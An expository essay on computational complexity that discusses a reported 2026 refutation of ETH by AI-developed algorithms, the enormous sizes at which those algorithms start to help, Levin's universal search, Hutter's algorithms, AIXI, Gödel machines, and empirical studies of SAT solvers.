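The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments instead of searching for one. If the count is above zero, the formula can be made true. Dias and Lima (2026) explain the method in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. For each assignment, a clause scores 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The product of the scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over all 2ⁿ assignments gives the count.

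Counting a formula's satisfying assignments takes much less computation when the formula splits into independent parts. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause mentions both groups, one can count each group separately and multiply the results, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because many clauses connect the groups however one divides the variables.

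OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually. It replaces some variables in some clauses with mixtures that depend on a number T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and at certain other values of T it nearly splits. The total H(T) is a polynomial in T, so enough information about it at those other values determines H(0), the count.

Dias and Lima give an example with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. The score of "a or b" is a + b − ab, which is also defined when a and b are not whole numbers. The example replaces x₂ with (1 − T)x₂ + T·x₃ in the second clause only. Multiplying the two clause scores for each assignment and adding up the eight products gives H(T) = 5 − 2T.

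At T = 1, the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃", which no longer contains x₂. The first clause has three satisfying assignments and the second has one, so H(1) = 3 × 1 = 3. H has slope −2, so H(0) = 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

For a large formula, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It uses sparsification, and then copies of variables that occur often, to reach formulas in which each variable occurs at most three times. This keeps the degree of H low.
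2. It picks several values of T. For each one it divides the variables into r groups and chooses mixtures that remove most of the connections between groups.
3. The remaining connections depend only on summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. The algorithm goes through every combination of summary values, and for each combination it counts the groups separately.
4. It computes H and several of its rates of change at each chosen T, and from these it reconstructs the polynomial and reads off H(0).

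Smaller groups take less time to search but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means computing more rates of change. The construction balances these tradeoffs by setting r close to √(log n)/(log log n)². Each group has at most 2n/r variables and takes up to 2^(2n/r) steps to search. Since r grows without limit as n grows, the share of variables that the algorithm must search exhaustively shrinks towards zero, which refutes ETH.

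But r grows extremely slowly. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, the formula gives about one group at n = 2^10,000, which means nothing has been split.

This version has (log log n)² in its exponent. OpenAI reaches the sharper bound in an appendix by combining tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also uses such a network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes where the algorithm's square root comes from. The algorithm arranges the network's nodes in a square grid and rewrites the calculation as a sum of terms. For each term, it merges either the rows or the columns, whichever takes less computation, and then repeats the process on the smaller network.

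Each extra level of this procedure multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 but squares the number of nodes the network needs. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the number of nodes to the fourth power. The formula must be large enough to supply those nodes, so halving the exponent repeatedly requires extremely large formulas.

### The size at which the new algorithms start to help

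If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and use base-2 logarithms, the new running time is 2^(f·n) with f = log log n / √(log n). f is 0.97 at n = 2²⁰ (about a million variables), 0.66 at n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 at n = 2^10,000. The earlier record of 1.307ⁿ corresponds to f = 0.386 at every size, so on these assumptions the new algorithm is faster only when n exceeds about 2⁵⁶⁰, or 10¹⁶⁸, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

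Although the running time is subexponential, with f = 0.66 a thousand times more compute adds about 15 variables, fewer than the 26 it adds under the old record. Even at n = 2^10,000, it adds only about 75.

The real constants, which OpenAI's paper doesn't state, greatly increase the input size needed to beat exhaustive search. Dias and Lima calculate that, with natural logarithms, the general bound would beat exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables if the constant were 3, and only above 10³⁵¹⁷ if it were 10. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version of the algorithm that attains the main bound just tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

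| Algorithm | Compared with | No gain below | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | Exhaustive search | 2^131,071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses | Majdoddin |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | Best earlier algorithms | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses | Majdoddin |
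| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | Best earlier algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | Majdoddin |

Majdoddin developed these improvements with Claude and published them within four days of the first announcement. The threshold fell from 2^33,858 to 2^420, but Majdoddin argues that a few more such reductions would not make the algorithm usable. He proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can give any speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, judging by the leading term of its running time. An algorithm that avoids this limit would need a kind of building block that nobody has yet constructed.

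This supports Fortnow's prediction on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers. It doesn't prove the prediction, because a future algorithm could lie outside Majdoddin's class.

A better growth rate can therefore leave every feasible computation unchanged. Even when people still believed ETH, it did not imply that any formula of practical size was hard, because c could have been tiny.

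### What fell with ETH

A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT also yields one for some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, Independent Set and k-Set Cover among them. Another is Cluster Editing, the task of adding or removing at most k links so that a network splits into separate, fully linked clusters. Researchers had refuted a conjecture that this problem has an algorithm subexponential in k, but their proof assumed ETH. The refutation of ETH reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm.

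The new algorithms do not help with other problems, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. For example, the natural way to express that a solution must be connected uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, even the sharper bound, which has n/√(log n) in the exponent, gives an exponent of about n√(log n), which is worse than the n of exhaustive search. The travelling salesman problem has the same difficulty. Even for SAT, the new algorithms require a fixed limit on clause length, and it remains open whether any algorithm can beat 2ⁿ by an exponential factor for clauses of any length.

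Many lower bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form, although a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues show that theorists can replace ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

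Under this hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues can still rule out a 2^(n^0.99) algorithm for 3-colouring a network. They lose only the ability to make finer distinctions, such as whether an exponent contains an extra factor of log n. The hypothesis would also keep the returns to compute low. At n = 1,000, a thousandfold increase in compute would let even a 2^(n^0.9)-step algorithm, which the hypothesis rules out, handle only about 22 more variables.

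The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, which never depended on ETH, or the unconditional lower bounds for generalised chess and planning under uncertainty. P versus NP is still open, and the new algorithms are far too slow to settle it. A polynomial running time nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so a polynomial algorithm would need an exponent proportional to log n. At a million variables, log n is about 20, while the new exponent is close to a million even with a constant of 1.

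### How good the evidence for ETH was

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow named SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture as strong assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted SETH in the same month. Experts' trust in such conjectures was therefore some evidence for them, but not enough to be certain of them.

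Much of that trust came from failed attempts to find better algorithms. Gasarch's November post on Computational Complexity includes notes he wrote two years earlier on why people believe such conjectures. For P ≠ NP, he finds another reason more compelling than the failures: a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He regretted that the 3SUM conjecture, which AI has also overturned, had no comparable support. ETH had less support of this kind than P ≠ NP, since a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't speed up all of NP.

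ETH was refuted in October 2026, so any argument that relied on it to show that a machine could never do something has lost its premise. The conclusion may still be right for problems of realistic size, but it now needs other evidence, such as measurements of the best available solvers. Replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis leaves the argument open to the same risk, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss which weaker hypotheses to use if that one is also refuted.

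## Theorems about algorithms that can solve any problem

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, published a theorem about a single algorithm for every search problem, whereas the algorithms that refuted ETH solve one family of problems. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) quotes the theorem, which says that the algorithm's running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added polynomial. Levin gave no proof and no hint of how the algorithm works. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he recalled that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract but let him include it in the 1973 paper.

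### Levin's universal search

A search problem is one where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as a satisfying assignment for a formula or a proof of a theorem. Levin's method takes three steps:

1. List all possible programs as strings of bits, in a language where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. Each extra bit halves the share.
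3. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it is a correct answer, and stop if it is.

The condition in the first step ensures that the shares never add up to more than 1. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, they would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time. If program 110 needs 1,000 steps to find and check an answer, it will have finished by the time the whole search has run for 8,000 steps.

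The general bound follows in the same way. Let A be any program that solves instance x in T_A(x) steps, including the check, and let ℓ(A) be its length in bits. After T steps of the whole search, A has had 2^(−ℓ(A))·T steps, so it finishes when T reaches 2^ℓ(A)·T_A(x). Another program may finish earlier. The universal search U therefore takes

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

steps. This holds for every program A at once, including the best one, and nobody has to know which one that is. A real computer can't start infinitely many programs, but it can work in rounds, doubling the total time in each round and admitting longer programs as it goes. Restarting every program in each round makes the search at most about four times slower.

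The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on x, so big-O notation omits it. By that measure, universal search is as fast as the best algorithm for any search problem, including algorithms nobody has discovered. For example, OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT in subexponential time, and one can use it to find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time. Universal search is slower only by a constant factor, so it has been able to solve satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in subexponential time since 1973, although nobody could have known this before the refutation in October 2026. If P = NP, it solves them in polynomial time. On a formula with no satisfying assignment, it never stops.

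### The size of the constant

The difficulty with universal search is the size of its constant factor. If the best program is 30 bits long, universal search takes up to 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, times as long as that program, so a problem the program solves in one second could take 34 years. Even for a 100-bit program, which is less than 13 bytes, the factor is about 10³⁰.

Every 10 bits saved makes the search 1,024 times faster, so a thousand times more compute lets it find programs only about 10 bits longer. This is the 2ⁿ row of the table in the first section, with program length in place of the number of variables. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would be 21 years before the search could find a 100-bit program as quickly as it finds a 30-bit program now, and almost 300 years before it could do the same for a 1,000-bit program.

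Levin's method also measures the difficulty of a single instance, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which growth rates can't do. He defines the Kt complexity of an answer as the smallest value of ℓ + log₂(T) over all programs that produce and check it, where ℓ is the program's length and T is its running time. A 20-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ steps and a 40-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps both have a value of 50, and universal search needs about 2⁵⁰ steps to get an answer from either.

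Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, proved that no universal search can reduce the exponential factor to a polynomial in program length unless P = NP. For any satisfiable formula, some program contains a satisfying assignment and prints it when given that formula. The program's length and running time are both proportional to the size of the formula. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would therefore find a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, without being given the program.

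Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous in practice. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so brains must contain a fairly efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need an internal language that wastes almost no bits, because each wasted bit doubles the search time. Levin sees a sign of such a language in people's broad agreement about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he calls this "just a feeling". He poses the formal version as an open problem, asking whether there is an algorithm for colouring networks with three colours that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of 10, even on an infinite subset of networks.

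The example of Fermat's theorem is weaker than it looks because the mathematicians who proved it could build on three centuries of earlier work, which made the missing part of the argument much shorter. Their success suggests that the constant can be small for a solver with a lot of relevant knowledge, but it is little evidence of how large the constant is for a solver that starts from nothing.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

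Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, which many problems lack. For example, checking the product of two large matrices with certainty may take about as long as computing it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the checking of answers with the checking of proofs about programs. His algorithm starts from any formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

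- The first gets 10 percent of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length and looks for proofs that some program p always gives the specified answer within some time bound.
- The second, also with 10 percent, works out those time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third, with 80 percent, runs the current best program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever the second process finds a better one.

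Let t_p(x) be the proven time bound for program p on input x. Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. People can usually compute a time bound such as 2n³ almost instantly, so for large enough inputs only the first term matters. The algorithm is then at most five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct and fast. OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication needs an exponent only slightly above 2.25 therefore also applies to Hutter's algorithm of 2002.

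The overhead is in c_p, which is roughly 40·2^(L+1)·L² for a proof of L bits. A proof of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) gives about 10³⁰⁹ steps. Even if a proof that short existed for a method that multiplies matrices in n^2.25 steps, searching for it would take longer than the multiplication until the matrices had about 10¹³⁷ rows. Trevisan's argument applies here too, so c_p can't be polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof unless P = NP.

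Hutter's theorem implies that one of the shortest programs for a problem is also the fastest, up to a constant factor. Once the inputs are large enough, a long and ingenious program can be at most five times as fast as Hutter's short one. On inputs that fit in a computer, it can be far more than five times as fast.

Theorists have known for decades how to achieve a nearly unbeatable growth rate in running time for general problem solving, but this has been of almost no practical use. Two general solvers with the same big-O running time can differ in speed by a factor of 10³⁰⁰. Growth rates are more informative for a single narrow problem, where the competing algorithms are explicit and researchers can calculate or measure their constant factors.

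### AIXI

Hutter's other construction, AIXI, is an agent that acts in an unknown world. His 2000 paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every program that would have produced its observations so far as a possible description of the world, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action up to some time horizon, and takes the first step of the best one.

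AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward when averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. Genewein and colleagues stress that it doesn't get the highest reward in every world, so a specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI needs no separate rule to balance exploration against exploitation, because an action that reveals something useful raises the expected later reward.

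No computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it considers never finish, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but we can never know whether it has settled.

Hutter's time-bounded version considers only decision-making programs that are at most ℓ bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an estimate of the reward it will obtain, and the agent follows the program with the highest estimate. To avoid choosing a program because its estimate is inflated, the agent uses only programs with a proof, at most L bits long, that they never overestimate. The initial search for these proofs takes about L²·2^L steps, and each later cycle takes about 2^ℓ·t steps. The agent's choice is always rated at least as highly as that of any program within the limits.

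*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's longer account, applies this to chess. The agent plays at least as well as any brute-force chess program that is ℓ bits long and takes t steps per move, provided the agent gets 2^ℓ·t steps per move. To match a 1,000-bit program that takes a second per move, the agent would need about 10³⁰¹ seconds per move. Hutter concluded that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions".

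Practical approximations of AIXI give up most of its generality. Joel Veness and colleagues built one in 2011 that considers only predictors with a short memory and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large model to predict internet text roughly approximates AIXI's prediction step, since both reward finding short descriptions of the data. They say the arguments that this approach could lead to superintelligence are incomplete and inconclusive.

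### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms never change their search procedure, so its inefficiency slows them down on every new problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and the goal it has to maximise. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now gives a better expected result than carrying on. The machine switches when the searcher finds both.

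This rule guarantees more than an immediate improvement, because the proof must show that switching now is better than carrying on and possibly finding a better rewrite later. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine that will last 100 years proves that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. The machine's goal can include the number of computation steps, so the machine can also reduce the constants that big-O notation ignores. Schmidhuber estimates that for universal search these constants are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to programs longer than about 415 bytes.

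But the first proof has to come from the original proof searcher, which uses a form of universal search. If the shortest program that generates a suitable proof is 100 bits long, finding it may take 10³⁰ times as long as running it. The machine isn't guaranteed to find any improvement in its lifetime. Some useful rewrites also can't be proved useful from the machine's axioms, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

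Later systems with similar names replace the requirement of a proof, which would take an impractical amount of computation, with a weaker guarantee. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that modify their own code and test each new version on benchmarks. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can also build on one that wasn't the best at the time. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requires a statistical test for each change and limits the probability of ever accepting one that isn't an improvement. With a total limit of 5 percent, for example, the first test could use up 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on. The tests get stricter as the remaining percentage shrinks, so the system also misses more real improvements.

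Self-modification also can't make an uncomputable problem computable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the agent's code, its archive and its method of improvement as data for a single fixed program that can simulate the agent. However often the agent rewrites itself, it can only solve problems that were already computable with the resources and information available to it, though it may solve them much faster.

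### How learning shortens the program

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a solution consists of five standard procedures of 200 bits each and 50 bits that connect them, for a total of 1,050 bits. A solver with a library of 1,024 useful procedures can refer to each one by a 10-bit number, which shortens the solution to 100 bits and reduces the slowdown from about 10³¹⁶ to 10³⁰. If the solver has also learned from experience which procedures are likely to occur together, it can describe each one in perhaps 2 bits and the connections in 10. The solution is then 20 bits long, and the slowdown is about a million.

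In the 1980s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic probability, described how past experience can speed up the search for a solution to a new problem, because parts of old solutions turn up in new ones. Putting this into practice required a way to learn which programs are likely, and nobody had a good one at the time.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) argues that large language models now provide it. The paper treats a model's written reasoning as a path through a search space. If a successful path has T steps and the model follows it with probability p, finding it takes about T/p steps. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens that the model writes once in a million attempts takes about a billion tokens to find. Training or a hint that makes the solution 1,024 times more likely saves 10 bits and reduces this to about a million tokens.

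The model needs a surrounding program to be an efficient solver, because some attempts may run almost forever. Achille and Soatto show that such attempts can make the average time to an answer infinite even when most attempts are short. The program has to divide the time between attempts or cut them off and restart. If 1 percent of attempts succeed within 1,000 tokens, restarting after every 1,000 tokens gives an answer after 100,000 tokens on average.

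Achille and Soatto's central theorem is that the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up from past data equals the number of bits of information the data and the solution share. This follows almost directly from the way they define search time, but it shows that each shared bit halves the search time. If an untrained search takes 2⁵⁰ steps and the solver can run only 2³⁰, it has to learn 20 bits about the solution. With a thousand times more compute, 10 bits are enough. With 2⁵⁰ steps it needs no knowledge, and they call a system that succeeds this way a savant. They warn that rising scores may come from longer searches instead of better understanding, and recommend measuring success per unit of compute.

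Learning can speed up a solver by a factor of at most 2^K, however much data it has, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process behind the data and the tasks. If that process takes only 100 bits to describe, the speed-up is at most about 10³⁰. Learning can therefore help most in a complicated world, contrary to the common intuition that learning works because the world is simple.

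Human writing seems to be complicated enough. According to an empirical regularity called Hilberg's law, the information that one long stretch of text shares with the next grows like n^β, where n is the number of tokens in each and β is about 0.8. One possible reason is that texts keep referring to a practically endless stock of facts, some very often and others hardly ever. From a generalised form of the law, Achille and Soatto derive the speed-up for a solution of T tokens after training on n tokens:

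log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − β·T / n^(1−β)

For T = 10,000 and β = 0.8, the first term is 1,585 bits, which is the most that training can save. With 10¹³ training tokens, the second term is 20 bits, so the search is about a million times slower than after unlimited training. With 10¹⁵ tokens, the second term is 8 bits, so the search is only 256 times slower. On these figures, a hundred times more data makes the search about 4,000 times faster.

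The formula leaves out a constant and assumes that the solver recognises every useful fact the first time it appears, so the figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. Achille and Soatto estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for about 100,000 training tokens, which they consider far too low for training from scratch. Their estimate is too optimistic because it uses an exponent of 1.25, whereas their formula for the amount of data, n proportional to T^(1/(1−β)), gives 5. Bringing the second term down to a single bit would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens, much more text than people have ever written. Experiments with trained models are a better guide to the actual returns.

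The theory also covers only tasks with a reliable checker, such as proofs or code with complete tests. Without a checker, the solver must also learn what counts as a good answer, and more search may only find answers that look good but aren't.

### No free lunch

A solver that handles every problem almost as well as a specialist seems to contradict the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if one counts only the distinct candidates they test.

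Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or containing a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever order you open them in, you find a prize on the first attempt in four arrangements, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the arrangement with no prizes. Opening one box tells you nothing about the others, so no strategy can do better. The proof for larger problems uses the same reasoning.

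The weak point is the average over all possible problems, because almost all of them are completely random. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign yes or no to every 20-bit string. Fewer than 2^1,000 of these, or less than one in 10^315,000, have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly every problem that a person could state in a few lines belongs to this minority. These problems have structure, so an algorithm can use what it learns from one candidate to choose the next.

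Universal search gives simple programs more weight, so it favors some problems over others. On a random problem, the best program for a given instance may have to contain the answer, which makes it about as long as the answer. The bound 2^ℓ(A) then gives roughly the time of an exhaustive search. This is consistent with the no free lunch theorem, which rules out a solver that is better than others on every conceivable problem but allows one that is far better on all the problems people care about.

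A solver's advantage has to come from assumptions that fit its problems. Genewein and colleagues argue that giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from better ways of deciding where to search.

### Is building a general intelligence intractable?

Even if a fast general solver exists, finding it might take an impossible amount of computation. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI theory, argued this in a forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*. If a score such as Legg and Hutter's measures a program's intelligence, designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes the optimisation problem of finding a program with a high score. Kosoy conjectured that this takes time exponential in the program's length. One of her reasons was that the known general methods of prediction are exponentially slow, but would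 become fast given a fast way to solve NP-complete problems.

An obvious objection is that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy answered that evolution may have been extremely lucky. In a large enough universe, intelligence would appear somewhere however unlikely it was, and observers would exist only where it had appeared. On this account, the human brain combines a hard component that arose by chance with an easy one that natural selection then improved quickly. Engineers would have to copy the hard component from the brain and could improve only the easy one.

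In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that an exponential cost doesn't show whether the human level is within reach, and Kosoy agreed. The reader also asked why the argument didn't rule out chess programs and image recognition too. Kosoy answered that narrow systems don't have to find arbitrary patterns or reason about arbitrary statements. Another reader objected that complexity theory describes how costs grow, so it is a poor guide to reaching one fixed level of intelligence, and added that a program can be short but slow, as simple 3-SAT solvers are. Kosoy replied that the relevant measure was Levin's, which counts running time as well as length.

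Events since then count against the conclusion that engineers would have to reverse-engineer the brain. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results ranging from refuting ETH to translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. The conjecture itself may survive because it concerns designing an intelligence from scratch, but developers trained these systems on a vast amount of human writing. In Achille and Soatto's terms, that writing contains many bits of information about how people solve problems, and each bit halves the search.

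Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more formal claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed of situations and the ways people behave in them. The engineer has to produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person in new situations, but only noticeably more often than chance. They proved that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no method can do this in polynomial time. They concluded that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable.

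Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones constructed to hide the solution to an NP-hard problem. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and the proof does not show that it is one of the hard ones. To repair the argument, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make some patterns much easier for real learning systems to learn than others.

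The reply seems right. Like the no free lunch theorems, this theorem covers a huge class of cases, most of which have no structure that a learner could use. If arbitrary distributions were allowed there too, the theorem would apply equally to learning how people add numbers or play noughts and crosses, yet machines learn both easily. To show that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, someone would have to identify a feature of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn.

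## Measurements of solvers and game programs

A theorem that covers every possible distribution of cases is little help in estimating how long real programs take on the cases people give them. Researchers have measured SAT solvers and game programs for decades, because anyone can check whether a formula has been solved or a game won.

### How SAT solvers learn from dead ends

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, a method that goes back to GRASP, a solver of 1996. It repeats four steps:

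1. Pick a variable and guess its value.
2. Work out what the guess forces. If all but one of a clause's terms are false, the remaining one must be true.
3. If some clause comes out false, trace the contradiction back to the guesses behind it, and add a new clause that forbids this combination.
4. Return to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value, and continue from there.

If a contradiction arises without any guess, the formula has no satisfying assignment.

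Suppose a formula contains the rules "if p and q, then r", "if q, then s" and "not both r and s". The solver sets p to true, guesses 20 unrelated variables, and then sets q to true. This forces both r and s to be true, which the last rule forbids. The solver adds the clause "not both p and q", jumps back to the point just after it set p, and sets q to false. Earlier solvers only undid their latest guess, so they could run into the same contradiction for each of the 2²⁰ settings of the unrelated variables.

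### Large easy formulas and small hard ones

Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that solvers of this kind easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Many such formulas come from bounded model checking, which determines whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps. The formula contains one copy of the circuit for each step.

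Planning problems can be translated into SAT formulas in a similar way. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, but if you limit the plan to a fixed number of steps, one variable per condition per step is enough to describe the states. A task with 10,000 conditions and a limit of 100 steps needs about a million of these variables. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites examples of solvers handling planning formulas of this size.

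Random formulas can be hard at a tiny fraction of that size. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three randomly chosen terms, and the difficulty depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. *A theoretical basis for efficient computations with noisy spiking neurons* (2014) puts the critical ratio for large formulas at about 4.26. Almost all formulas below it have a satisfying assignment, and almost none above it do. Formulas far below the ratio are easier because they have many solutions, and those far above it are easier because a solver reaches contradictions after a few guesses. Near the ratio, experiments cited in *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* found that running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. No available solver has been able to solve some formulas with only a few hundred variables.

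The number of variables in a formula is a poor measure of its difficulty. A formula with 300 variables can be infeasible to solve, while one with 10 million takes minutes, so one can't infer the value of extra compute from the size of the formulas that solvers already handle.

### The structure that solvers exploit

The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have a hidden structure. To identify it, Zhang, Xia and colleagues took 766 circuit-checking problems, increased the number of steps K from 1 to 100, and solved each formula from scratch (*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, 2026). Solving time grew linearly with formula size for 333 problems, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 gave too few data points to classify.

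With a solver that lacks clause learning, the same test produced fewer linear cases (169) and more exponential ones (236), so clause learning changed the apparent growth rate as well as the constant factor. These labels come from curves fitted to at most 100 sizes, and a curve that looks linear up to K = 100 could still steepen at larger K.

The formulas in the easy and hard families did not differ in any obvious way. Their ratios of clauses to variables were similar, and in both groups the variables formed tight clusters. One circuit took exponential time for odd values of K and linear time for even ones.

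A better explanation comes from Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. A formula about 100 steps of a circuit is easy to refute if a solver can work through it in order and carry forward only a short summary, such as "after step 10, the counter is never above 7". They call such a sequence of summaries a proofdoor. If a formula with n variables has k parts and each summary has at most c clauses, it has a proof of unsatisfiability whose length is

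O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c)

Here w measures how tangled each part is, and s is the number of clauses from one summary that any clause in the next summary depends on. At w + s = 10 the exponential factor is 59,049, and at 40 it is about 10¹⁹. The proof stays polynomial if w and s grow no faster than log n.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a real solver works in this way. One version of their test finished for 133 linear families and 18 exponential families. The solver built up the summaries in order for 102 of the linear families and 7 of the exponential ones. The test timed out for another 53 exponential families, so the comparison includes few hard cases.

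The solver also depends on the order in which engineers write a formula's clauses and terms. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled that order in the linear families, solving times rose by 738 percent on average, even though shuffling does not change whether a formula is satisfiable. Engineers design circuits in stages and list the stages in order, which helps the solver choose its guesses.

None of this gives a practical way to predict how difficult a formula will be. Singh and colleagues proved that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of given dimensions is NP-hard. Garey and Johnson complained in 1979 that nobody could predict which exponential algorithms would be fast in practice, and that is still largely true.

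### What faster hardware buys

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
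| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver solved 106 formulas on the old computer, while the best old solver solved 93 on the new one. Twenty years of hardware progress let GRASP solve 3 more formulas and let MapleSat19 solve 118 more, so the benefit of faster hardware depended heavily on the algorithm. The comparison probably overstates the newer solvers' advantage, because developers had often used this set of formulas for tuning.

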